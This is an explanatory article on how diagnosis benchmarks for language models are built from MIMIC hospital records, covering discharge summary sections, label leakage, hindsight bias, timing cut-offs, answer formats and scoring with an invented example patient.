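# Testing language models on diagnosis from hospital notes: label leakage, partial credit and validity

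## What does a hospital record contain, and what does a diagnosis benchmark ask of it?

A diagnosis benchmark is a fixed set of patient cases with reference diagnoses, the answers that count as correct. Researchers use it to score the diagnoses given by a language model, a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write text in response to a prompt. If a benchmark uses hospital records, its cases are real patients, with names and other identifying details removed. Researchers put part of a patient's record into the prompt, ask for the diagnosis, and compare the model's answer with the reference diagnosis, or with several if the case has more than one.

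The task resembles a doctor's work with a new patient, which starts with a complaint and a few measurements and moves towards a diagnosis. The builder of the benchmark tries to recover that early information from a finished record that already contains the diagnosis. Much of the trouble with these tests comes from this step, because hospital staff finish the most readable part of the record last.

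The diagnosis also changes during a stay. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of emergency admissions, separates the working diagnosis from the discharge diagnosis. A clinician forms the working diagnosis at admission, from incomplete evidence, to justify the admission and decide what to do next. The discharge diagnosis comes after the full hospital course. A benchmark can use either as the correct answer, but if a model sees only the admission evidence and has to match the discharge diagnosis, nobody could have solved some of the cases at that point, for example because the deciding test result came back on the third day.

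### Why researchers turned to real records

The first medical tests of language models used multiple-choice questions from licensing exams. An exam question supplies the relevant facts in a tidy paragraph and a short list of possible answers, but a doctor seeing a patient starts with neither. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on emergency room notes, describes how the field moved to real clinical data as researchers realised that exam scores were weak evidence of usefulness in a clinic. It also reports mixed results from earlier studies. OpenAI's o1 model beat physicians on published teaching cases, yet in randomised trials physicians with access to GPT-4, an older model, did no better at diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources. Those trials tested doctors using a model rather than the model alone, so they are better evidence of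 the model's usefulness than of its ability.

Mehandru and colleagues frame the problem as one of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its builders say it measures. Researchers may report an exam score as evidence of clinical reasoning when the questions measure recall of facts. Real notes are closer to what a doctor reads, but using them does not establish which ability a correct answer demonstrates. Mehandru and colleagues find that even recent benchmarks that use real documentation concentrate on recall and the final diagnosis.

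### The discharge summary, part by part

Most of these test cases start from a discharge summary, the long document that hospital doctors write at the end of a stay. In *MIMIC-IV-Ext-BHC*, Aali, Van Veen and colleagues (2025) prepared 270,033 summaries from one Boston hospital, which averaged about 2,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) each.

Several people contribute to a discharge summary. *A Quality Improvement Approach to Improving Discharge Documentation* describes the routine at one US hospital. House staff, who are doctors in training, add to an electronic template throughout the stay. A resident signs the result, typically on the day of discharge, and the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, co-signs and can edit it. Other hospitals will differ in detail, and the federal rules in North Dakota Courts' *Federal definitions of designated medical records*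 allow them 30 days after discharge to record the final diagnosis and complete the record. A sentence near the top of a summary may therefore have been written on the first evening of the stay or the last afternoon, and usually the text doesn't show which.

The discharge summary opens with the chief complaint, which gives the patient's reason for coming in a few words. Emergency staff record it within minutes of arrival. The history of present illness follows and describes how the current illness began and developed. The admitting doctor questions the patient, usually on the first day, and writes this history in an admission note. Whoever writes the discharge summary commonly reuses that text and may shorten or rewrite it. Besides the patient's own account, the history often includes what the emergency department found and did.

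The past medical history covers what was true before the patient fell ill, including chronic conditions, earlier operations, family history, smoking and drinking. Staff could in principle have known all of it when the patient arrived. The physical examination records what a doctor saw, heard and felt. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset that splits the Boston summaries into their sections, has examinations for 294,708 admissions, usually one from admission and one from discharge. Careless extraction can therefore give a model findings recorded after the patient had recovered.

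Laboratory values and imaging reports follow, under the heading "pertinent results". Laboratories and radiologists produced each result at a definite time, but the summary's writer chose which ones to include, knowing most of what had happened during the stay. The section is therefore far from the full list that the ward doctor had to sift through.

The brief hospital course comes next. In it, the author describes what the team thought and did, often problem by problem, and explicitly names the diagnoses. The remaining parts also date from the end of the stay. The discharge diagnosis usually has a primary entry and several secondary ones. The medication lists cover what the patient took at home and what they should take after discharge. The instructions explain in plain language what happened and what the patient should do next.

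A discharge summary is written for the next doctor and the patient. *A retrospective analysis of discharge summaries from a tertiary care hospital* lists the six components required by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals: the reason for hospitalisation, significant findings, procedures and treatment, the patient's condition at discharge, instructions, and the attending physician's signature. The list does not include what the team believed on the first day. A good summary leaves out early ideas that turned out to be wrong, but a test of diagnosis would need those most.

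Doctors also divide notes under four headings, which benchmark builders often borrow: subjective, objective, assessment and plan. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) explain in *DiReCT* that the subjective part holds what the patient reports, including the chief complaint and the history of present illness, and the objective part holds examination findings and measurements. The assessment is the physician's analysis of the patient's condition, and the plan sets out treatment and further tests. In a discharge summary, the brief hospital course and the discharge diagnosis correspond to the assessment, and the medications and instructions to the plan.

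The assessment and plan in a note contain the clinician's own opinion. "Likely pneumonia" is a conclusion the clinician drew from the cough and the X-ray, and an order for antibiotics implies the same conclusion. A model that receives either one gets a doctor's answer along with the evidence. For this reason, Wang and colleagues gave their models only six sections from the subjective and objective parts of the note. Even so, a history of present illness, which belongs to the subjective part, can include the emergency doctor's opinion.

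### An invented patient

The following record is fictional, much shorter than a real one, and arranged to show how the parts fit together. The three underscores mark where a name would have been removed from a real record.

| Part of the summary | Text (invented) | When the hospital had the information |
|---|---|---|
| Chief complaint | Shortness of breath | Minutes after arrival |
| History of present illness | Ms. ___ is a 78-year-old woman with three days of cough, fever and worsening breathlessness. She has had little to eat or drink since yesterday. In the emergency department her chest X-ray showed pneumonia and she received ceftriaxone and azithromycin. | Symptoms at arrival; X-ray and antibiotics some hours later |
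| Past medical history | High blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoarthritis. Takes lisinopril, metformin and ibuprofen. | Before arrival |
| Examination on admission | Temperature 38.4 °C, pulse 128 and irregular, blood pressure 104/62, 26 breaths a minute, oxygen saturation 89% on room air. Crackles at the base of the right lung. | First hours |
| Pertinent results | White cells 16.2 (high). Creatinine 2.1 mg/dL; 0.9 three months ago. Electrocardiogram: irregular rhythm, no P waves. Chest X-ray: consolidation in the right lower lobe. | First day |
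| Brief hospital course | Pneumonia: improved on antibiotics. New atrial fibrillation: metoprolol for rate, apixaban to prevent stroke. Acute kidney injury: due to dehydration and ibuprofen, resolved with fluids. | Over the stay; text from the end |
| Discharge diagnosis | Primary: pneumonia. Secondary: atrial fibrillation, acute kidney injury. | Discharge |
| Discharge medications | Apixaban, metoprolol, metformin. Stop ibuprofen. | Discharge |
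| Instructions | You came to the hospital with a lung infection. Your heartbeat was also irregular. | Discharge |

The reference diagnoses are pneumonia, atrial fibrillation (a disorder in which the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of beating regularly) and acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function). Suppose a model sees everything in the record through the pertinent results. Pneumonia is an explicit diagnosis because the word appears in the history. The other two are implicit because the model has to infer atrial fibrillation from the electrocardiogram and kidney injury from the fact that creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, has more than doubled.

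When a patient has several correct diagnoses, marking the whole answer right or wrong is not enough. Precision (P) is the share of predicted diagnoses that match a reference diagnosis, and recall (R) is the share of reference diagnoses that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low when either is low. If a model answers "pneumonia, heart failure" for the invented patient, it matches one of the three reference diagnoses, so its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.4.

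### MIMIC, the usual source

Many of these benchmarks take their cases from MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a family of databases from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes the released records of critical care patients from 2001 to 2012, including 38,597 adults with 49,785 hospital admissions. Its successor, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), extends well beyond intensive care. It covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022, of whom 223,452 had at least one hospital stay.

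MIMIC-IV comes in modules that researchers can link through patient identifiers. The hospital module has admissions, laboratory results, prescriptions and billing codes, and the intensive care module has detailed charting. Two companion databases matter most for diagnosis. *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) covers about 425,000 emergency department stays from 2011 to 2019. For each patient, it has a list of medicines taken at home and a triage record with the chief complaint, vital signs, a pain score and an urgency level from 1 to 5. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains the free text, with 331,794 discharge summaries and 2,321,355 radiology reports.

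To protect patients, the MIMIC team replaced each identifying detail in the notes with three underscores. They also shifted all of each patient's dates into the years 2100 to 2200 by one random offset, chosen separately for each patient, so two measurements taken four hours apart remain four hours apart. A benchmark builder can therefore cut off the structured data at a chosen moment, such as the time of admission, but the sentences in a discharge summary have no time stamps.

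Access is free but controlled. A researcher has to become a credentialed user of PhysioNet, the site that hosts the data, complete a course on research with human data, and sign a data use agreement. The terms for MIMIC-III forbid attempts to identify patients.

Hospitals also record diagnoses as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which they use for billing and statistics. The invented patient would have J18.9 for pneumonia, I48.91 for atrial fibrillation and N17.9 for the kidney injury. According to MIMIC's documentation of its *diagnoses_icd* table, trained staff determine the hospital codes by reading the signed notes, and the hospital bills for them at discharge. The codes are ranked, but coding rules affect the order. For a patient with sepsis, the infectious agent must come first and sepsis second. Coders assign a separate set of up to nine codes for each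 emergency department stay, after the patient leaves the department. One admission can therefore have three lists of diagnoses (emergency codes, hospital codes and the written discharge diagnosis), and each benchmark builder has to pick one as the reference.

MIMIC-IV lacks the document that a diagnosis benchmark needs most, a note written by the emergency physician at the time. MIMIC-III had notes from during the stay, and *Using natural language processing to identify acute care patients* drew 418,393 notes from it, 70% by nurses and 23% by physicians. The note module of MIMIC-IV has only discharge summaries and radiology reports. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, an audit of how builders construct benchmark cases, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) stress that the database therefore has no history of the present illness recorded at the bedside. The triage record survives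 from the first minutes, but only about 60% of admissions in their test set had one. A builder who wants a fuller history has to take it from the discharge summary.

That makes label leakage possible, where the model's input contains information that gives away the reference diagnosis and that a doctor would not have had when making it. Whether something leaks depends on the moment the test is meant to reproduce. In the invented record, the word "pneumonia" in the history is clearly a leak if the test is meant to reproduce triage, but much less clearly one if it is meant to reproduce the moment when a doctor has just read the X-ray report.

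Hindsight is the subtler kind of leakage, because it can occur even when the text doesn't name the diagnosis. It arises when someone who already knew the answer wrote or selected the text. The invented history mentions that the patient had little to eat or drink, which helps to explain her kidney failure. She may have volunteered this on arrival. It is equally possible that the resident kept this detail in the summary, and left out other things she said, because the resident knew by then that her kidneys had failed. Zhu and colleagues observe that readers of real summaries cannot tell from the text alone why such details are there.

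## How is a hospital record turned into a test case?

The builder of a diagnosis benchmark decides which patients to include, when the model must make the diagnosis, what it may read, what form its answer takes, and how to separate test patients from training patients. These decisions change the test's difficulty so much that scores from two benchmarks can be impossible to compare, even though their patients all came from the same Boston hospital.

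Six benchmarks illustrate the different designs. In MIMIC-CDM, which Hager, Jungmann and colleagues built for *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (2024), a model investigates abdominal pain by requesting test results. DiReCT (Wang and colleagues, 2024) requires the reasoning behind a diagnosis as well as its name. *CLIBENCH* (Ma, Ye and colleagues, 2024) draws patients from all the hospital's specialties and uses billing codes as the reference. In *CliniBench* (Grundmann, Frick and colleagues, 2025), models predict the discharge diagnoses from the admission part of the summary. The two newest benchmarks, EarlyDx (Li and colleagues) and EDBench-CP (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), cover emergency patients. EDBench-CP, described in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, focuses on chest pain.

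| Benchmark | Cases | What the model reads | Latest evidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CDM | 2,400 patients, four abdominal diseases | History first; examination, laboratory and imaging results on request | No fixed time | One diagnosis in the model's own words |
| DiReCT | 511 notes, 25 disease categories | Six sections of the discharge summary | No fixed time | One diagnosis, with reasoning |
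| CliBench | 1,081 test stays, all specialties | Admission sections, test results, earlier diagnoses | End of the stay | A list, matched to full ICD codes |
| CliniBench | About 331,700 notes, 69,677 of them for testing | Admission sections without test results | Admission, judged by section heading | Exactly 20 diagnoses, matched to short ICD codes |
| EarlyDx | 154,834 emergency encounters | Measurements, reports and earlier history | Time of admission | A list in free text |
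| EDBench-CP | 9,302 chest-pain encounters | Triage record and history first; priced tests on request | 6 or 12 hours after leaving the emergency department | Primary and secondary diagnoses in free text |

### Choosing the patients

Wu and colleagues started with 202,441 emergency stays that led to a hospital admission. They kept the 155,193 with a discharge summary, which they needed for the history, the examination and the reference diagnosis. Of these patients, 13,538 had chest pain as their chief complaint in either the triage record or the summary. In the final set, 1,887 patients had complained of something else at triage, such as breathlessness or weakness, and their chest pain appeared only in the summary. Such presentations are most common in women, older people and people with diabetes, so searching only the triage records would have given the benchmark a larger share of textbook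 cases.

They then removed 4,236 encounters. The largest group was 2,149 transfers from other hospitals, where doctors had already investigated the patient. Another 212 patients had a chief complaint that was already a diagnosis, such as "STEMI", a type of heart attack. They also removed 110 patients with injuries, who follow a separate route through the department, and 1,765 who had no electrocardiogram (ECG) recorded while they were there.

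Transfers are a problem for any benchmark of this kind, because these patients often arrive already diagnosed and without their early test results. Hager and colleagues removed every patient whose history named the disease, and most of them were transfers. Li and colleagues have no such rule. Their sample record describes a 60-year-old man whose complaint reads "SAH, Transfer". SAH stands for subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, which is also the reference diagnosis. The rules of EDBench-CP would exclude him on two grounds.

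Leaving out transferred patients makes the test harder and closer to a diagnosis from scratch. It also removes a real part of emergency work, since a doctor who receives a transfer still has to check what the other hospital concluded. Even after Wu and colleagues excluded the transfers, 1,888 of the remaining histories, about a fifth, mentioned investigations done elsewhere.

Excluding records with missing data can also change the mix of patients. The 1,765 patients without an ECG included 160 with heart attacks and 43 with pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). MIMIC has an ECG from another time for 72% of those heart attacks, so much of the gap comes from how the database links its records. Hager and colleagues required an examination, laboratory tests and abdominal imaging for every patient. Li and colleagues kept patients with incomplete records and wrote "None" in the empty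 fields, which is less tidy and probably more realistic.

A more basic choice is whether to select patients by their complaint or by their final diagnosis. Hager and colleagues selected by diagnosis. They searched the ICD codes for four diseases, read the discharge diagnoses by hand, and kept a patient only if one of the four was listed first and none of the other three was present. That left 957 patients with appendicitis, 648 with cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), 538 with pancreatitis and 257 with diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the bowel). Each case has one clear answer, which makes scoring easy, but a doctor seeing a patient with abdominal pain can't assume that the cause is one of these four diseases.

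Selecting patients by complaint, as Wu and colleagues did, puts the model closer to the doctor's position, but it makes the list of possible answers very long. The 94 most common primary diagnoses cover only half of their patients, and the most common, "chest pain", accounts for only 7.4%. Doctors write "chest pain" as a discharge diagnosis when they have excluded the dangerous causes and found no specific one.

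EarlyDx excludes patients whose only recorded diagnosis is a symptom. Li and colleagues describe their set as every emergency stay that ended in admission, but their datasheet also requires at least one emergency diagnosis that is not a symptom or an ill-defined code. This requirement probably explains most of the gap between their 154,834 encounters and the 202,441 stays that Wu and colleagues started with. It gives cleaner reference diagnoses, but it also means the benchmark cannot test whether a model refrains from naming a disease when it should.

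A random sample of hospital stays contains few uncommon cases, so Ma and colleagues sampled evenly across the chapters of the ICD and then added patients from hospital services that were still underrepresented. This makes a model's weakness in an area such as skin disease easier to see, but the average score no longer estimates how well the model would do on the hospital's usual mix of patients.

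All six benchmarks contain only patients admitted to the hospital, so they leave out the many people whom emergency doctors examine and send home, often after deciding that nothing serious is wrong.

### Fixing the moment of diagnosis

The simplest way to recreate the moment of admission is to select sections of the discharge summary by their headings. Grundmann and colleagues kept nine sections that they judged to be available at admission, including the chief complaint, the history of present illness and the admission examination. They dropped the hospital course, the discharge diagnosis and the test results. One of the nine, "major surgical or invasive procedure", looks misplaced, because Hager and colleagues used the procedures section of the same summaries to find out which operations patients had during their stay. If that section lists the removal of an appendix, the model can diagnose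 appendicitis with almost nothing else from the note.

In CliBench, Ma and colleagues also cut the summary down to its admission sections, but for the diagnosis task they added laboratory and radiology results from the whole stay. A model can therefore see a scan from the fifth day that established the diagnosis. This is fair if the reference is a list of discharge codes, since some of those diseases were found only late in the stay. But CliBench therefore measures how well a model interprets a completed investigation without the doctors' commentary, and provides little evidence about early diagnosis.

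MIMIC-CDM includes laboratory results from one day before admission to the end of the stay, but keeps only the first value of each test, to approximate a patient who has not yet been treated. A case therefore doesn't show the patient at one clear moment. The first routine blood count usually comes from the first hours, while the result of a test that doctors first ordered on day four comes from day four. Keeping only first values also hides trends, so the case doesn't show a value rising as the patient gets worse.

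EarlyDx has the strictest cut-off of the six. Li and colleagues removed everything from after the recorded time of hospital admission and did not use the discharge summary of the current stay. They assembled the input from parts of the database that have times or dates: the triage record, vital signs, home medicines, laboratory results, ECG readings, heart ultrasound and radiology findings, plus history from earlier admissions. The median emergency stay lasted about 4.6 hours, so the emergency doctors had usually finished most of their work by the cut-off. MIMIC doesn't show when the doctors settled on a diagnosis, so Li and colleagues used the time of admission as an approximation.

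Even with an exact cut-off, "before" is ambiguous because a laboratory result in MIMIC has two times. The event time is when staff took the blood, and the other is when the result became readable in the record. Suppose the cut-off is admission. A nurse draws blood at 14:00, the hospital admits the patient at 14:30 and the result appears at 15:12. By event time the result falls before the cut-off, although no doctor could have read it by then. Li and colleagues found a median gap between the two times of 1.2 hours for laboratory results and 1.8 hours for radiology reports.

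They used event time for the main benchmark, then tested the effect of switching to the time when results became readable. The switch removed 19.3% of the radiology reports and 2.7% of the laboratory results, and changed the input for about a quarter of the encounters. The F1 of the model they had trained for the task fell from 0.546 to 0.512. Using event time therefore makes the test a little easier, but not enough to undermine it.

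In EarlyDx, only 16% of encounters have any laboratory result from before the cut-off, while 74% have an ECG and 65% a radiology report. Li and colleagues explain that the results of admitted patients typically have a time stamp at or after admission. Even so, 16% is surprisingly low for people who had spent several hours in an emergency department. Another possible cause is that millions of laboratory tests in MIMIC-IV have no link to any admission, as Hager and colleagues mention, so anyone building test cases has to match them to a stay by patient and time. A procedure that looked only for tests with an admission number would miss many of the early ones, though it is unclear whether this happened in EarlyDx.

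Missing information changes the task, whatever the cause. Without a creatinine result, for example, a model would have to guess at the invented patient's kidney injury from her age, medicines and low blood pressure, or leave it out.

Wu and colleagues instead extended the window beyond the emergency stay. It opens one hour before arrival, because staff often record the first blood tests before the official arrival time. It closes six hours after the patient leaves the department for ECGs and imaging, and twelve hours after for laboratory results. They included results from after departure because doctors rule out a heart attack by measuring troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and measuring it again some hours later. With a cut-off at departure, only 21.5% of patients had repeated measurements. The figure rose to 61% with six more hours, 74% with twelve and 77% with twenty-four,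 so they stopped at twelve.

EDBench-CP gives a model more evidence but makes it less clear which point in the patient's care a case represents. The model can read results that the emergency doctor never had, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the admission examination may also have taken place after the emergency stay.

### Deciding what the model reads

In DiReCT, the model receives six sections of the discharge summary at once: chief complaint, history of present illness, past medical history, family history, examination and pertinent results. Together they average about 1,075 tokens. They contain everything relevant, and the summary's author has already left out much of the irrelevant information.

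Even so, the sections did not always contain enough evidence to justify the recorded diagnosis, sometimes because a test was missing. The annotators added plausible findings of their own to 73 of the 511 notes. Given the original notes and an outline of the diagnostic steps, GPT-4 turbo, OpenAI's 2023 model, correctly diagnosed 33% of these 73 patients. With the added findings, it correctly diagnosed 55%. The additions made the cases solvable, but they also mean that about one in seven cases in the dataset includes invented findings.

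Other builders withhold evidence until the model requests it. In MIMIC-CDM, the model starts with the history of present illness and can then request an examination, particular laboratory tests or a scan. Hager and colleagues had to compile a dictionary of synonyms and standard test panels so that the program could recognise requests however the model phrased them. In this format, a model can also fail by never ordering the test that would have given the answer. To separate poor ordering from poor interpretation, Hager and colleagues also made MIMIC-CDM-FI, a version that presents all the relevant information at once.

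EDBench-CP works in a similar way but adds prices, which Wu and colleagues took from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. In one published case, a 55-year-old man has severe chest pain. The model first receives his triage record, which gives a pulse of 124, and a history of three weeks of pain on exertion. An ECG for $15 shows a fast heartbeat and no clear cause. Blood tests for $45 show a normal troponin, which argues against a heart attack, but a high D-dimer, which can be a sign of a clot. A chest X-ray for $33 is clear. Only a CT scan of the blood vessels in the chest, for $281, shows the pulmonary embolism, with clots throughout both lungs. A model that stopped at the normal troponin would miss this diagnosis, but would save most of the $661 that the full sequence costs with repeat blood tests and an ultrasound of the heart.

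The model may take at most 20 steps and decides when to give its diagnosis. Prices discourage the model from ordering everything, which would turn the task back into reading a complete record.

This design can only return results that are in the hospital record. If a model orders a test that the hospital never performed, the program in EDBench-CP replies that no result is available and charges for the test anyway. A sensible line of investigation that differs from the hospital's therefore earns nothing. Wu and colleagues point out that the model can also infer from the reply that the treating doctors did not think the test was worth ordering.

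The history of present illness is the hardest document to decide how to handle. Wu and colleagues argue that a model given only a triage complaint of "chest pain" could do little more than order every test, and that doctors rely on the patient's account to choose among them. They had a language model rewrite the history in the discharge summary as a doctor might have written it when the patient arrived. Hager and colleagues and Wang and colleagues kept the original text but removed mentions of the diagnosis. Li and colleagues left the history out, so their models have less information about how the illness began.

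### Choosing the form of the answer

A closed list of diagnoses is the easiest format to score. The final diagnoses in DiReCT come from a list of 65. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 turbo named the right diagnosis in 64% of cases when it had the list and in 7% when it did not. They attributed the drop to inconsistent names for the same disease, but the instructions also differed between the two runs. A list therefore narrows the possibilities and gives the model the names the scorer will accept.

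DiReCT also requires the model to explain its diagnosis. Nine physicians marked the findings in each note that support the diagnosis, an average of 8.5 per note, and explained how each one supports it. Three senior experts checked their work. Researchers can therefore tell when a model reaches the right answer from the wrong evidence. The labour involved is probably one reason the benchmark has only 511 notes.

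A candidate set is a shorter list that goes with a particular case. In CAMP (2026), the set includes distractors, which are wrong diagnoses placed among the right ones. The difficulty depends heavily on the distractors. For the invented patient with pneumonia, the model could easily dismiss a broken wrist but would have to weigh the evidence to rule out a pulmonary embolism. Even with good distractors, the model doesn't have to think of the diagnosis unprompted, which is often the hard part for a doctor, and it can sometimes find the answer by elimination.

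With free text, the model has to produce the diagnosis itself, and the answer can be as specific as the evidence allows. Li and colleagues measured how much detail a code list would lose. The emergency records in EarlyDx contain 13,172 different diagnosis titles, which fall into 2,152 categories if a test builder keeps only the first three characters of the ICD code. One category, S62, which covers fractures of the wrist and hand, combines 210 titles that differ in details a surgeon would want to know: the bone, the side of the body and whether the pieces have moved.

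Coarse categories can hide clinically important differences between diagnoses. If the invented patient's code for atrial fibrillation is shortened to I48, it also covers atrial flutter, a related but distinct rhythm disorder, so a model that answered "flutter" would get full marks. The drawback of free text is that someone has to decide whether two different phrases mean the same disease. Both EarlyDx and EDBench-CP use an LLM judge for this, a second language model that compares the answer with the reference.

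CliBench and CliniBench combine the two formats. The model can answer in ordinary words, and a program finds the ICD code whose description is closest in meaning. Models therefore don't need to have memorized thousands of codes, but a poor match can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. CliBench then compares the codes at five levels of detail, from 21 broad chapters down to the complete code, so an answer can be right about the type of disease but wrong about its exact form. CliniBench compares only the three-character categories.

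The number of answers matters as much as their wording. DiReCT has one reference diagnosis per case and EarlyDx about 1.4, while CliBench averages 13, including many long-standing conditions. CliniBench requires every model to give exactly 20 diagnoses so that researchers can compare language models with older classifiers that rank all possible codes. Its patients average 10 to 18 codes, depending on the part of the dataset. For a patient with three codes, like the invented one, at least 17 of the 20 answers would be wrong however good the model was.

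### Keeping patients apart

Several of these benchmarks come with training cases, and many people in MIMIC went to hospital more than once. CliBench's training set for diagnosis has 119,211 stays from 64,716 patients. If one stay of a patient with cirrhosis and diabetes is in the training set and the next is in the test set, a model could do well by recognising the patient's history. Builders should therefore split the data by patient rather than by stay.

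Ma and colleagues and Li and colleagues both kept each patient's records together, so that no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. Li and colleagues first dropped encounters in which the evidence at admission did not even partially support any of the recorded diagnoses, which left 113,814 encounters for training and 6,975 for testing. Overlap is not a problem in MIMIC-CDM, because each of its 2,400 patients appears only once. For CliniBench, Grundmann and colleagues report a stratified split of 70% training, 10% validation and 20% test notes, but do not say whether they kept each patient's notes together. This matters especially in CliniBench because in some experiments the model is also given the most similar training notes with their diagnoses, and the most similar note may well be from the same patient's previous admission.

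No split protects against text that a model was exposed to before the benchmark was built. Li and colleagues looked for signs of this by giving models the first half of a radiology report's findings and asking them to continue. Two commercial models from 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, exactly reproduced a small share of the ten-token sequences in the hidden half, while an open model, Nemotron-550B, reproduced none. Standard radiology phrases could explain matches this short. Li and colleagues conclude that the test does not establish memorisation, but that they cannot rule out earlier exposure for the two commercial models.

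## How does the answer leak into the notes, and how do builders remove it?

A discharge summary reveals the diagnosis in many places besides the line headed "discharge diagnosis". The table lists the main ones, each with a line from the record of the invented patient, who had pneumonia, atrial fibrillation and acute kidney injury.

| Route | Line in the invented record | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
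| Diagnosis named outright | "her chest X-ray showed pneumonia" (history) | Pneumonia |
| Synonym or abbreviation | "a lung infection" (instructions) | Pneumonia |
| Clinician's comment or conclusion | "due to dehydration and ibuprofen" (hospital course) | Kidney injury, through its cause |
| Treatment or procedure | "she received ceftriaxone and azithromycin" (history) | Pneumonia, for which doctors often give these two antibiotics together |
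| Hospital course | "New atrial fibrillation: metoprolol for rate, apixaban to prevent stroke" | Atrial fibrillation, by name and by treatment |
| Discharge medications | "Apixaban, metoprolol, metformin. Stop ibuprofen." | Atrial fibrillation and probably kidney injury |
| Detail chosen in hindsight | "0.9 three months ago" (results) | Kidney injury, because the old value shows that the high creatinine is new |

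Even a missing drug can be a clue. The invented patient took lisinopril, a blood pressure medicine, at home, but it is not among her discharge medications. Doctors often stop lisinopril when the kidneys are failing, so a model that compared the two lists could guess at the kidney injury even if the notes didn't mention her kidneys.

Synonyms cause more trouble in real notes than in the invented one, because doctors constantly use abbreviations such as "AF" for atrial fibrillation, "AKI" for acute kidney injury and "PNA" for pneumonia. Other words point to a disease without naming it. Zhu and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on case summaries from MIMIC. The words it weighted most heavily included "melena" (black stools), which suggests bleeding in the gut, and "flatus" (passing wind), which doctors ask about when they suspect a blocked bowel. A patient could have mentioned either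 on arrival, so a builder can't simply add them to a list of forbidden words.

A single sentence in a real history often leaks the answer in several ways. Wu and colleagues give the example "started on heparin for possible NSTEMI given ST depressions and troponin 0.08", which contains a treatment, a suspected heart attack, an ECG finding and a blood result, all recorded after the patient arrived. When they cleaned the histories of 9,275 chest-pain patients, they removed test results from 90% of them, events in the emergency department from 89%, treatments from 80%, diagnoses from 51% and outcomes from 15%. Zhu and colleagues found similar leaks in many kinds of emergency admission, where 52% of histories contained a diagnosis word and more than 40% listed a procedure. Deleting only the names of diseases therefore leaves most of the later information in the history.

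Radiology reports need separate treatment because they contain both findings, which describe the image, and an impression, which gives the radiologist's conclusion. In the invented record, "consolidation in the right lower lobe" is a finding, and "pneumonia" is a conclusion drawn from it. Hager and colleagues kept only the findings in MIMIC-CDM because the impression would have made the task trivial. However, the findings can reveal the diagnosis almost as plainly. For 791 of the 957 patients with appendicitis, the report described the appendix as dilated, enlarged or full of fluid.

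EDBench-CP keeps the radiologist's impression in its imaging reports. In the published case of the man with clots in both lungs, a model that orders the CT scan reads "Pulmonary emboli involving all lobes". Emergency doctors read the same reports, so this is fair if the test is about choosing investigations. But the model gets credit for deciding to order the scan and hardly any for interpreting it.

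Leakage can also come from outside the record, when a model orders a test that the hospital never performed. EDBench-CP returns no result in that case, but some other benchmarks have a second language model make one up, and this simulator usually has access to the final diagnosis. To check for leakage, Zhu and colleagues ran five simulators with and without the diagnosis, then used a classifier trained on real results to measure how strongly the invented laboratory results suggested the true disease. Adding the diagnosis changed this measure by at most 1.4 percentage points. The simulators also had the discharge history, which often contained the answer already, so this comparison alone can't rule out leakage. But none of their five preplanned tests found leakage into the simulated results.

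### Dropping whole sections

The easiest way to remove leaks is to drop the sections that doctors write at the end of the stay. Lu, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, did this for CAMP, a system in which several copies of a language model act as specialists and vote on a list of candidate diagnoses. They removed the diagnosis, medications, instructions and condition recorded at discharge, the follow-up plan, and the place the patient went next. They kept the sections from admission and the stay, including medicines. If the invented patient's record listed the drugs she received on the ward, a model could still infer atrial fibrillation from the apixaban.

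Lu and colleagues do not list the brief hospital course among the sections they removed, but it was probably absent from the notes anyway. Their source dataset stores it separately from the rest of the summary, and they used the same masked notes for a second task in which the model had to write the hospital course.

In *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on a language model's internal representation of each record to predict which of seven broad groups the main diagnosis belonged to. They removed the parts of the summary that state the diagnosis directly, such as the discharge diagnosis and the final impression. They kept the brief hospital course, along with the chief complaint, history, examination and test results.

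This does not seem to test diagnosis, because the cut can leave the answer in the note. In the invented record, it would remove "Primary: pneumonia" but keep "Pneumonia: improved on antibiotics". Liu and colleagues also supplied laboratory results and medicines from the whole stay alongside the note.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, and they recommend treating the task as help with coding at discharge. Keeping the hospital course makes sense for that purpose, because hospital coders read it too. Their 89% accuracy therefore applies to coding a finished stay and does not show that a model can diagnose a new patient.

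They also made a version that masked telling keywords such as "sepsis", "NSTEMI" and "heart failure". These keywords appeared in 96.5% of admissions, about 93,000 times in total, or roughly seven times per admission. Some mentions must concern old illnesses or diseases that doctors had ruled out, since every patient's summary was checked for keywords from all seven groups. Still, the count gives an idea of how often the answer remains in a summary after the end is cut off.

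### Deleting names and phrases

A more precise method is to keep the useful sections and remove only the words that reveal the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues did this by hand for DiReCT, deleting any description in the six sections that disclosed the primary discharge diagnosis. A person can recognise an abbreviation or indirect description that a word search would miss, but while manual removal is feasible for 511 notes, it is hardly so for 100,000. The person doing it also knows the diagnosis, which makes it hard to judge which details would reveal it to a reader who doesn't.

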